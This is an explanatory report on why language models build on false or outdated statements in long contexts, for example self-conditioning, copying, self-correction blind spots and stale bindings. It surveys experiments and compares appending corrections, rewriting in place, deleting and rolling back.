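# False and outdated statements in long language-model contexts: rewriting them in place or appending a correction

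## What happens when a long context contains a false or outdated statement?

A large language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes how probable each possible next token is, given all the text before it, which is called the context. It then adds one token and repeats the computation. The context includes the user's messages, the developer's instructions, any documents and tool results, and everything the model has written so far in the exchange. A false sentence in the context is an input to this computation just as a true one is, whether it came from a person, a search engine or the model itself.

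A model's general knowledge is stored in its weights, numbers that training fixed before the conversation began, while its context is new each time. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers, likens the context to a working memory. On some of the company's Claude models, it can hold up to a million tokens, the length of several long novels, but Anthropic says that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

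### How the history comes back at every step

By default, a chat model keeps nothing between requests, so the chat program sends the whole conversation again each time, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs developers to do. OpenAI also describes each request to its models as independent and stateless. Both companies offer to store the conversation on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend old messages, but the model still has to process those messages, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in a chain of responses as input.

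Agents, which are programs that let a model act through tools, work the same way at greater length. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The program combines instructions, tool definitions and the user's request into a prompt. The model then generates either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A single request can set off hundreds of these rounds. The running record of reasoning, actions and results is called the agent's trace.

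Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ACR*, write this down for a dialogue of user messages u and model responses a. The history at turn t is

Hₜ = [u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁],

and the model's task is to find the response a with the highest probability P(a | Hₜ, uₜ), given that history and the newest message. (In practice most systems sample from the probable responses and do not always take the top one.) The formula has no term for whether an entry is true. If a₂ contains a mistake, then a₂ is part of H₃, of H₄ and of every history after that, including the ones that come after somebody has noticed the mistake.

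When a conversation nears the size limit, Codex and Claude can both replace its older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic also lets developers clear old tool results, and on some Claude models the service drops the model's private reasoning from earlier turns. These removals depend on the conversation's length or the text's age or type, and none of them involves a check for truth. A summary can make matters worse by keeping a false statement and dropping the tool output that would have exposed it.

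### Never true, no longer true, or wrong since training

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a health check to a small web service. At step 3, the agent writes in its trace that the service listens on port 8080 (a port is the number at which a program accepts connections). At step 5, it writes a script that calls port 8080 every minute, and at step 7 it opens that port in the firewall. At step 9, it runs the script.

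In the first version of the story, the statement at step 3 is a false claim, meaning it was never true. The agent writes that the port is 8080, a common default, without opening the configuration file, which has set it to 9090 all along. At step 9 the script fails with a refused connection. At step 10 the agent writes that the service must be crashing on start-up, and it begins to look for a bug in start-up code that works correctly.

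In the second version, the agent reads the file at step 3, and the file does set the port to 8080. The script works at step 9. At step 12 the user asks for a different port, and the agent changes the configuration to 9090 with a shell command. The script still calls 8080, so it fails at step 14. The statement at step 3 is a stale claim, meaning that it was correct when the agent wrote it but a later change made it false.

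A check at step 3 would have caught the false claim but not the stale one, because finding stale claims requires checking again after things change. The two cases also have different histories. In the stale version, the test at step 9 really did succeed on port 8080, so replacing 8080 with 9090 throughout the trace would create a record of a test that nobody ran.

Both versions leave dependent text, meaning later text that the agent derived from the faulty statement. The script and the firewall rule depend on step 3, as does the crash diagnosis in the first version. Correcting the line at step 3 leaves all of these unchanged. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which new information silently invalidates something in an assistant's memory, found that current systems have particular difficulty with such knock-on changes. It also found that a model can recognise a memory as outdated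 and still fail to act on the update.

An error can also come from the model's trained knowledge. Suppose the service is a well-known product whose default port changed after the model's training ended. The model's weights still encode the old number, but the context contains nothing to repair until the model writes that number down. Deleting the line then removes the false claim from the context, but the model can still produce it again. Short of retraining, the remedy is to put the right number into the context.

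An outdated statement can cause wrong answers even when the context also contains the newer fact. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, using 74 questions about facts that had changed once. For each question, the model saw four numbered statements and an instruction that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the statements were the newest fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered every question correctly. When the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and all 50 wrong answers across the two models gave the old value.

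The facts in that benchmark are artificial, though, and the "outdated" value is often true in the real world. A model might first read that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is true, and later that Thomas Kyd did. If it answers "Beaumarchais", it could be relying on its training or on the outdated statement, and Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot separate the two. The failure also occurs in larger models. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "stale binding" for cases where a model answers with an old value of a variable although the current one is also in the context. It reports wrong current-state answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on long operation logs.

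### Four responses

Suppose that at step 15 the agent runs a command that lists open ports, and the output shows 9090. The command is an external verifier, a checker outside the model's own pass over the context. There are four ways to handle the statement at step 3.

| Response | The line at step 3 | Later steps | End of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append a correction | still 8080 | still there | a new message: the port is 9090 |
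| Rewrite in place | now 9090 | still there, some of them still built on 8080 | nothing new |
| Delete the statement | gone | still there, some of them still built on 8080 | nothing new |
| Roll back to step 2 | gone | gone | the context ends at step 2 |

Existing agents mostly have reason to append corrections. If the working directory or the permissions change during a Codex session, the program adds a new message in the same format as the original and leaves the original alone. Bolin gives cost as the reason. The service stores its computation for the beginning of a prompt in a prompt cache, and can reuse it only while that beginning stays exactly the same. After an edit near the top, the model has to process everything that follows again. But appending leaves two port numbers in the context, and the next output depends on which one the model uses.

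Rewriting a false statement in place leaves no old version to compete with the correction. Shen and colleagues include this operation in their system as fact rectification, which they contrast with the usual practice of appending. The system divides the history into units and passes each to a verifier. Units that pass stay as they are, and a rewriter replaces those that fail with new versions in the same positions. A program can make these changes because the history a model reads is text that the program sends. Anthropic notes that developers can write earlier messages in the model's name themselves. The exception is Claude's private reasoning blocks, which carry a cryptographic signature, and the service returns an error if anyone has altered them.

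Deleting the false statement is simpler, but the context then no longer states the port, and the model can easily derive 8080 again from the script and firewall rule that still contain it. Automatic deletion also tends to use criteria other than falsehood. For example, the noise-filtering operation in Shen and colleagues' system drops units whose similarity to the current question falls below a threshold. It would keep a false statement about the port when the question is about the port, because the two are highly similar.

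Rolling back cuts the history at a point before the error and continues from there. Shen and colleagues call this path pruning, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers users a version of it, a rewind command that restores the conversation, the code or both to an earlier prompt. Rolling back is the only one of the four methods that removes all dependent text at once, but it also removes any sound work done since step 3. The discovery that 8080 was wrong is lost too, so the model may well guess 8080 again.

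Rewinding a conversation may not undo changes the agent made outside it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's rewind does not undo file changes the agent made through shell commands, which is how it edited the configuration in the stale version of the example. If a user rewinds to just before that edit, the port is 8080 in the conversation but still 9090 in the configuration file, so the rewind itself has introduced an outdated statement.

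### A real case: Gemini playing Pokémon

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how false statements can cause problems over a very long run. In March 2025, Joel Zhang, an independent developer, began a public stream in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Pokémon Blue*. Zhang's program turned the state of the game into text and the model's replies into button presses. The context held recent actions, which the program replaced with a summary every 100 turns. Every 1,000 turns, it compressed the summaries again. The model also maintained a list of goals. A mistaken conclusion could therefore survive in a goal or a summary long after the program had cleared the actions that led to it.

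Google calls this "context poisoning". Misinformation about the game ended up in many parts of the context, including the goals and the summary, and could "often take a very long time to undo". Meanwhile, the model pursued impossible or irrelevant goals. When a guard blocked an entrance, it planned to enter and leave a house in the hope that the guard would move. At other times, instead of trying to walk out, it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, which costs the player half their money and returns them to a healing centre. The essay *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* later defined the term more generally as an error that enters the context and that later steps refer to repeatedly. The essay uses "context clash" for new information that contradicts what is already in the context, which is closer to the case of an outdated statement and its update.

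One of the errors came from training. In *Pokémon Blue*, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in return for a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, the guard wants tea, a special item that does not exist in the original. Gemini spent many hours looking for it. For the second run, the prompt included an instruction to play as a complete newcomer and disregard prior knowledge of the game. Several mix-ups of this sort did not recur, although Google suspects the instruction also kept the model from using some useful knowledge.

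As a safeguard, Zhang's program had a second instance of Gemini read the same context every 25 turns and criticise the play, partly to point out hallucinations. Google says this critic was also a source of fixations, perhaps because sharing the player's context left it with little independent evidence against a false goal.

Google also observed that once the context grew well past 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history and made fewer new plans. It considers this problem closely related to the poisoning. Google calls the observation anecdotal, and the same caution applies to its whole account. It doesn't count the poisoned stretches, and nobody reran the game with the false entries rewritten or deleted, so we don't know how many hours a repair would have saved. Gemini still completed the game, after 813 hours. A second run took 406.5 hours, using a later preview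 of the model and a program that Zhang no longer adjusted during the run.

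## Why does a model keep building on its own false statements?

A model might repeat a false claim because it lacks the correct information, but an early experiment found that models also justify wrong answers with claims they can identify as false. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions were whether a number was prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities.

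ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always wrote "yes" or "no" first and explained afterwards. ChatGPT was right 39.87% of the time and GPT-4 16.6%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685. When each model was asked about the false claims from its explanations in a new session, without the wrong answers in context, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87%.

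Zhang and colleagues call this pattern hallucination snowballing and trace it to the first word of the answer. A model does a limited amount of computation before each token, too little to test whether a large number is prime, so it sometimes begins with the wrong word. The rest of the answer then has to be consistent with that word to stay coherent. Asking the models to think step by step before answering eliminated the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Snowballing still occurred, because mistakes in the reasoning steps also stay in the context. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that the model could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

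The recognition rates may be somewhat too high because the answer that counted as recognition was always "no". A model that tended to answer "no" to such questions would have scored well without recognising anything. Still, later studies with better controls have found the same gap between what a model can recognise and what it corrects. The four main explanations for this gap can be tested because each implies a different remedy.

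| Explanation | Why the false claim persists | What should help if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Likely continuation | After a text with errors in it, more errors are the probable next text | Making the earlier text correct |
| Copying | Words already in the context become more probable, whatever the context says about them | Removing or rewording those words |
| Commitment | The model gives extra weight to statements it takes to be its own | Attributing the statement to someone else |
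| No check | The model could find the error but never starts looking for it | Forcing the first word of a check |

### Histories with a chosen number of errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the first explanation with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In the simplest version, the user sends one word per turn and the model replies with the running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

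The researchers gave this task to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs, and the error rate per turn rose as the runs went on. Either the growing length of the context or the growing number of the model's own mistakes in it could be responsible.

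To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with made-up ones in the same format. They varied the share of wrong replies from none to all and measured accuracy at turn 100. The score covers only the latest update, so a model loses no points for starting from a wrong total. For example, if the previous reply in the history is 50 and the new word is worth 7, then 57 counts as correct even if the true total is something else.

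When the history contained only correct replies, any loss of accuracy since the first turn had to come from length. The smaller models did lose accuracy, while three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed nearly perfect. As the share of wrong replies in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell in the large models too. Sinha and colleagues use the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. They report that this effect becomes stronger in larger models, and suggest that this is because larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of a text, including a text full of mistakes.

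This is good causal evidence because the experimenters decided which replies were wrong. In an ordinary run, a difficult stretch could cause both the early and the late errors. The fully correct history also amounts to an in-place correction of every earlier reply by someone who knew all the answers. The experiment had no version with appended corrections, so we can't tell from it which method works better.

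Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason privately before each answer, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, may weaken the tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. Or each turn may get a fresh start because the reasoning from earlier turns is no longer in the context. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. This task makes it easy to ignore those answers, because the user's messages still list every word.

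Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma3 models still did worse as the error rate in the history rose. This test is less clean, though, because a program also had to write all the earlier reasoning. When the history contained only bare answers, the models stopped reasoning after a few turns, even though the instruction to reason was still in the prompt. This incidental observation from the same work fits the likely-continuation explanation well.

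The researchers also tried two remedies. First, they told the models to check the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks used up the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check itself. Second, the researchers kept only the most recent turns in the context. Gemma3-12B then lasted longer without mistakes, and the fewer turns they kept, the better it did. But removing turns also shortens the context, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the errors. The method also suits a running total unusually well, because the latest total is all the model needs from the past.

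To see whether agents behave similarly, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, such as when an agent kept rephrasing a search and paging through irrelevant results. These are rough estimates, since the researchers were looking for the pattern and call the correctness of such steps subjective.

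### Inheriting an error and making new ones

In the port example, the agent carries the number 8080 into every later step. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested this kind of inherited error separately from fresh mistakes. Qwen3-8B, with thinking disabled, processed a long list of records and numbered each reply. Without interference, it never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the number in a single reply, around step 100, by 10. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. Each new number was the previous one plus one, so Sinha and colleagues' scoring would count every step as correct even though every number was wrong.

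Serval leaves several explanations open. The model could be treating its last number as authoritative, applying a rule of adding one, or continuing a visible pattern, and the instructions had asked it to carry the number forward. The result is still worrying for long agent runs, because one wrong value was enough and the model never went back to counting the records.

Some false histories do less damage than this. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested three small models on questions they had answered correctly, then answered falsely under pressure from the user. A final message told them to answer from their own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. With the whole episode in the context, one model, L3b, got 16 of 46 questions right, compared with 42 after a neutral exchange. The other two, Q4b and DS8b, each lost only three correct answers, out of 31 and 34 respectively, which could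 be chance. The history also contained the user's pressure, so we can't say how much of L3b's loss came from its own false replies.

The effect of a model's own earlier replies also depends on the prompt. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) ran nine models on 36-turn dialogues, with either their own earlier replies or the correct ones in the context. Under light prompts, the choice of replies made no difference. Under a prompt overloaded with instructions, models given their own replies deteriorated within the first ten turns and never recovered, while results with the correct replies stayed stable. Part of the decline came from a loop in which a model that had answered with a bare acknowledgement became more likely to do so again. Averaged over all prompts, correct replies in the context did not significantly improve the main measure of similarity to the reference replies,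 and a score for avoiding hallucinations fell from 2.9 to 2.4.

### How much of it is copying?

A model that repeats its own error may simply be repeating words. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in agents that see a tool call fail. The program adds the failed call and its error message to the trace, which is supposed to lead the model to try something else. In six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters), this record made the same call more likely. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the one that failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

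The failure record contains both the wording of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan used a third version of the trace, in which a neutral message acknowledged the call without revealing how it had gone. Let a be the failed call and write L for the logarithm of its probability in each version. Then

L(after failure) − L(before) = [L(after neutral message) − L(before)] + [L(after failure) − L(after neutral message)].

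The first bracket measures the effect of having the words present, and the second measures the added effect of reporting the failure. The words accounted for 83% of the effect. Reporting the failure made repetition slightly more likely for tool calls, where the error message repeats the tool's name, and slightly less likely for program repair. Replacing the exact call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the increase.

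Copying in this sense can't explain the running-sum result, because a wrong total at turn 100 is usually a new number, with no earlier line to copy it from. A general tendency to continue error-filled text can't explain much of Gumaan's result, because most of the effect appeared when nothing in the trace marked the call as an error. So at least two mechanisms seem to be involved. It is less clear how much copying matters in large models, since Gumaan found that the copying effect shrank with model size, and all the models in this test were tiny by current standards.

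### Context pollution in real conversations

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for the problem in 150 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs. GPT-5.2 generated 729 replies in these conversations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each one for what the researchers call context pollution, in which a model relies too heavily on its earlier replies and carries over errors, inventions or habits. Claude flagged 104 replies (14.3%), spread over 59 conversations (39.3%).

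In the most common type, with 39 cases, the model stuck to the content or approach of an earlier reply when the user had asked for something different. Another 30 replies reused code that no longer fitted. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for code based on UMAP, a technique for drawing complex data as a flat map, and later asked for another technique, t-SNE. The new code kept a distance setting from the UMAP version, which introduced a bug. That setting had been appropriate for the first request, so pollution covers more than false claims. The model repeated a false fact from an earlier reply in only 27 replies, under 4% of the total.

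To test whether length alone caused the problem, Huang and colleagues took the 96 replies of the three most common types. They kept the user's messages but replaced every earlier model reply with unrelated text of the same length, from Wikipedia or random Python code. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and Claude found no pollution in any of the 96 new replies.

This rules out length as the cause, but a near-total disappearance was to be expected, because a model can't carry over a setting or a false fact that is no longer in the context. Some of the flagged replies might also have had no error on a second attempt with the same history, and the researchers don't report rerunning them. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler in its earlier replies, calling it "unrelated garbage text". Huang and colleagues take this as a hint that the model may give its earlier replies special weight because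 they are its own.

The researchers also tested what a model loses when it can't see its earlier replies in full. GPT-5.2 and three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the small Qwen3-4B) answered users in 350 real conversations, using different versions of the history. GPT-5 compared each answer with one based on the full history, on quality and on whether it stayed on topic. The table counts the models whose answers were better than those with full history, statistically indistinguishable from them, or worse by a small margin the researchers treat as negligible.

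| What the model saw of the history | Comparable in quality | Comparable in staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 models |
| Only the latest exchange | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 models |
| User's messages, with all replies omitted | 1 of 4 models | 2 of 4 models |
| Nothing before the current message | none | none |

Summaries did best, often beating the full history. This fits the copying explanation, because a summary keeps the gist of a reply but not its wording. In one example, a user who had earlier received a long piece of code asked for a new function with a different name and input. The model reused the old code when it had the full history, but wrote the new function when it had summaries. Omitting replies altogether did more harm, because users often refer to them. But 36.4% of the later user messages were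 entirely self-contained, which helps explain why the models could respond with so little context.

The histories in this comparison came from the logs, so the "own" replies were mostly written by other models. When the researchers used replies that each model had actually written, omitting them often made little difference to quality. They also used 103 school maths problems revealed piece by piece, a set-up from Laban and colleagues' work on multi-turn conversations. Models lose accuracy in that format, and omitting earlier replies recovered part of the loss. The answers to these problems are numbers, so the result doesn't depend on a model's rating of quality.

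The other results depend on model judges. One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's verdicts and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on staying on topic. The pollution counts are less reliable, because the researchers reviewed only a subset of the flagged replies and Claude's average confidence in the three main categories was about 0.75. The 14% figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

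Even so, the study casts doubt on the idea that thinking solves the problem, because GPT-5.2 still produced polluted replies while reasoning at medium effort. A thinking model can ignore its old answers in the running-sum task without losing anything, but in a real conversation it has to work out which earlier material the user wants it to build on.

### Correcting the user but not itself

Experiments so far vary what is in the history. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) kept the error the same and changed only who seemed to have made it. In one version, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues a reply of its own that already begins by saying the answer is 3. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the user's error but not the same error in its own reply.

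Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply ÷ accuracy when it is in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a drop from 80% to 20% is a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, tested on three sets of problems ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. Among commercial models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, since the same model could correct the same error when the user made it.

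Adding the word "Wait" after the error and letting the model continue cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With thinking disabled, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own replies without "Wait" and 79.3% with it. The word doesn't identify the error, so the result strongly supports the "no check" explanation. But it does hint that something is wrong, and because every statement in the test was an error, the test didn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct statement.

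Tsui traces the missing checks to training data. In five common collections of training conversations for ordinary chat models, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per example. Reasoning models accordingly showed little or no blind spot, and training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%.

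In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) planted errors in reasoning and trained models to notice and correct them. Performance barely improved, even on simple tasks, and the training carried over poorly to errors the models made themselves. Even when a model caught its error, it often repeated the original mistake. A failure to check doesn't easily explain this, because the model had already noticed the error. The repetition suggests copying or the influence of the earlier text.

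The difference between planted errors and real ones also affects how to interpret Tsui's headline figure of 64.5%. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models certainly had the knowledge to correct the errors they caught, but they may have lacked it for the rest. The 64.5% therefore measures how strongly an error's position affects correction in a controlled test, not the share of everyday errors that a model could fix.

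Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models retract their own wrong answers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where she was born. They kept only the wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately, then let the model continue its original answer. Llama retracted 26% of these answers, Olmo 13% and Qwen 11%. On a second set of questions, which asked for the child of a named parent, Llama retracted 15%, Olmo 1.5% and Qwen 3%.

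Often the models stopped too soon. On the first set, Llama ended the sentence right after the name 74% of the time. Adding the word "is" after the name, which forced the model to keep going, raised its retraction rate to 57%. But on the second set, adding "is" made no real difference, so continuing to write doesn't always lead a model to check what it wrote.

Yang and Jia then trained a simple classifier on the models' activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text, to tell right answers from wrong ones on unrelated quiz questions. The classifier was poor at telling whether the models' own answers were correct but much better at predicting whether the models would retract them. When the researchers shifted the activations towards "wrong", the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones. Shifting them towards "right" brought retractions almost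 to zero.

This suggests that the models had not registered the error when they answered, so they weren't concealing it. Their internal state represented the wrong name as correct, even though a separate question could bring up the fact that contradicted it. This also helps explain why extra words can be useful. Models that went on to mention the person's birthplace added a fact to the context that could count against the answer.

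### Do models defend statements because they are their own?

Tsui's comparison changes both who wrote the error and when the model can correct it. The model begins a new reply after an error in the user's message, but has to interrupt itself halfway through a reply when the error is its own. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of this timing. The comparison also doesn't cover earlier replies that the model has already finished, which contain most of the false statements this report is concerned with.

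Experiments that change only who a text is attributed to are better suited to this question. *Who Flips?* (2026) showed seven models an argument against an answer they had given. The models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when the prompt said they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session than when the argument was anonymous. Similarly, *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that the same content about a moral dilemma swayed a model far more when the prompt presented it as the model's own past judgement. Copying can't explain these differences, because the wording didn't change. But the effect was large only in older models and much smaller in the five newer ones.

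Other evidence goes against commitment. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) offered models from four families a fix for a draft they had just written, after confirming that the fix was good. Models that had written the draft rejected the fix 15.3% of the time, and fresh models rejected it 20.4% of the time. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that models favored their own drafts. When models rejected a fix, it was almost always because they saw a flaw in it. These models were given a correction, whereas Tsui's had to notice the error unprompted. I would therefore give commitment a smaller role than copying or missing checks, at least in recent models.

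### What remains conjecture

The likely-continuation explanation is the hardest to isolate because it nearly describes what language models do in general. Copying a phrase can be a likely continuation, and so can ending a reply without a retraction, if retractions were rare in the training text. The running-sum experiment shows that errors in the history cause more errors, but it doesn't show which process inside the model is responsible.

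Tsui's results give some reason to think that several processes are involved. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Tsui compared the activations when an error was in the user's message with those when it was in the model's reply. Shifting the reply activations towards the user-message activations made the models correct themselves more often, while a random shift of the same size generally didn't. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it must work in some other way. Nobody has yet identified how it works, and both models are small. A further question is how attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, selects between an old value and a new one.

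It is also unclear why thinking protected the Qwen3 models from self-conditioning. An experiment could test this by keeping their old reasoning in the context instead of removing it. If accuracy then fell as the errors increased, the protection more likely came from starting fresh at each turn. If accuracy stayed stable, the protection more likely came from the models' training.

The best repair depends on the cause. If a false statement does harm mainly through its wording or the pattern it sets, the model will do better once the statement is removed. If the main problem is that the model never starts checking on its own, a prompt to check or an outside correction could be enough, even with the false statement still in the context.

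## Why can an outdated value win over the current one?

A model may answer that a port is 8080 even though its context also contains an update to 9090. Most experiments suggest that the model registers both values and then uses the outdated one, rather than missing the update. This can happen even when the history contains no mistakes, so it is a separate problem from self-conditioning.

Psychologists use the term "proactive interference" for older memories that get in the way of newer ones. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, turned a classic experiment on this into a test for language models. The model reads a stream of updates, each of which gives a new value to one of 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "landform". The stream might set visual art to Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat, with updates to other categories mixed in at random. At the end, the model has to name the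 current value of every category, which is the last one the stream gave for that category.

The number of updates per category, n, ranged from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of n:

accuracy ≈ a − b · log n,

where a and b differ between models. Each doubling of n therefore cost about the same number of percentage points. The pattern held for models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, although larger models declined more slowly. Nearly all the wrong values at low n were earlier values of the same category.

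More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. The stream always had 46 categories with 125 or 350 updates each, and only the number of categories in the question changed. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to report two categories and scored below 5% when it had to report all 46. Length alone can't explain that drop, but the number of old values per category didn't change either, so this control shows only that recalling the current values of many updated categories at once is harder.

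Telling the models to ignore old values hardly helped. Shortly before the final updates to a category, Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all the previous ones. At 100 updates, accuracy rose by less than 10 percentage points, and GPT-4.1 mini did worse. Many wrong answers were now values from just before the instruction. When asked where the answer would be, the models correctly responded that it was at the end, but this didn't improve their answers.

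It worked better to interrupt the updates with a fake exchange, made up of a question about the current values and an invented reply, and then present the remaining updates as a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) also found only a small benefit from instructions, in a test of personal memory with small models. Telling the model to use the most recent dated entry raised accuracy from 62.9% to 65.4%, compared with 84.2% when the prompt contained only facts that were still valid.

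### Old values of the right variable

Guo and colleagues used a simpler task to separate the effect of old values from the effect of prompt length. One variable changes several times, and unrelated lines fill the prompt up to a fixed length. When the variable never changed, Qwen2.5-7B was almost always right. With two old values in the prompt, it scored 91% at 20 lines and 70% at 80 lines. With eight, it scored 51% and 38% at those lengths. The old values caused the errors, and longer prompts made the problem worse.

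Across the prompts with two, four and eight old values, Qwen2.5-7B gave 333 wrong answers. Of these, 331 were old values of the variable in question, and the other two were values of something else in the prompt. *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) reports almost the same proportion in three other tests of small open models, each with a person's mood, job or favourite colour changing repeatedly. In those tests, 2,007 of 2,009 errors were overwritten values. The prompts were at most a few hundred tokens long, far too short for length to explain the errors. Storing the weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, made the problem worse. With 64 values in the stream, compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits per weight reduced its accuracy from 81.0% to 68.3%.

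Larger models handled more changes before failing in the same way. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o answered 7 of 50 prompts incorrectly, each time with an old value. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also made errors. All three models answered every prompt of the same length correctly when the variable had never changed.

Stale binding seems to account for nearly all errors mainly in tasks where one variable changes many times. Guo and colleagues also examined two existing benchmarks, where a smaller share of the errors were earlier states of the thing in question. The share was 1.4% on BABILong, which hides facts in long texts, and 25.9% on Entity Tracking, which asks what is in a set of boxes after a series of moves.

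### The current value is still readable

Guo and colleagues tested whether models lose the current value internally, using 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about food, music or learning style. Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value in 589 dialogues and Llama-3.1-8B in 634. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict which of 21 possible values was current, and tested it on dialogues it had not been trained on.

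On dialogues where the models gave an old value, the probe assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama. These probabilities were about 7 percentage points lower than on correctly answered dialogues, but probes trained on shuffled labels reached only 3.2% to 6.4%. A trace of the current value was therefore still present when the models failed, though it was a little weaker.

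A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Dokme and Heck (2026) also got a less clear result in *Lost with a Map*, where they tested eight open models on dialogues in which a user asks an assistant to search for something and then changes a detail. Probes could recover both the old and the new value where the user had stated them. But just before the model wrote its search query, a probe correctly identified the current value only 48% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

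The difference may come from when each probe reads the activations. In Guo and colleagues' dialogues, the probe reads them after the final question has named the variable, while Dokme and Heck's probe reads them before the model has written which detail it is about to fill in. A poor probe result also doesn't mean the model lacks the information. When the probe chose the wrong value, three of the larger models still chose the right one 76% to 82% of the time.

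### Attention to the old value

Each of a model's many attention heads computes a query vector for the current position and compares it with the key vector of every earlier token. The closer the match, the higher the token's score and the more information the head takes from it.

Guo and colleagues measured how much attention went to the old values and to the current one as the models began their answers:

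old-value share = attention to old values ÷ (attention to old values + attention to the current value).

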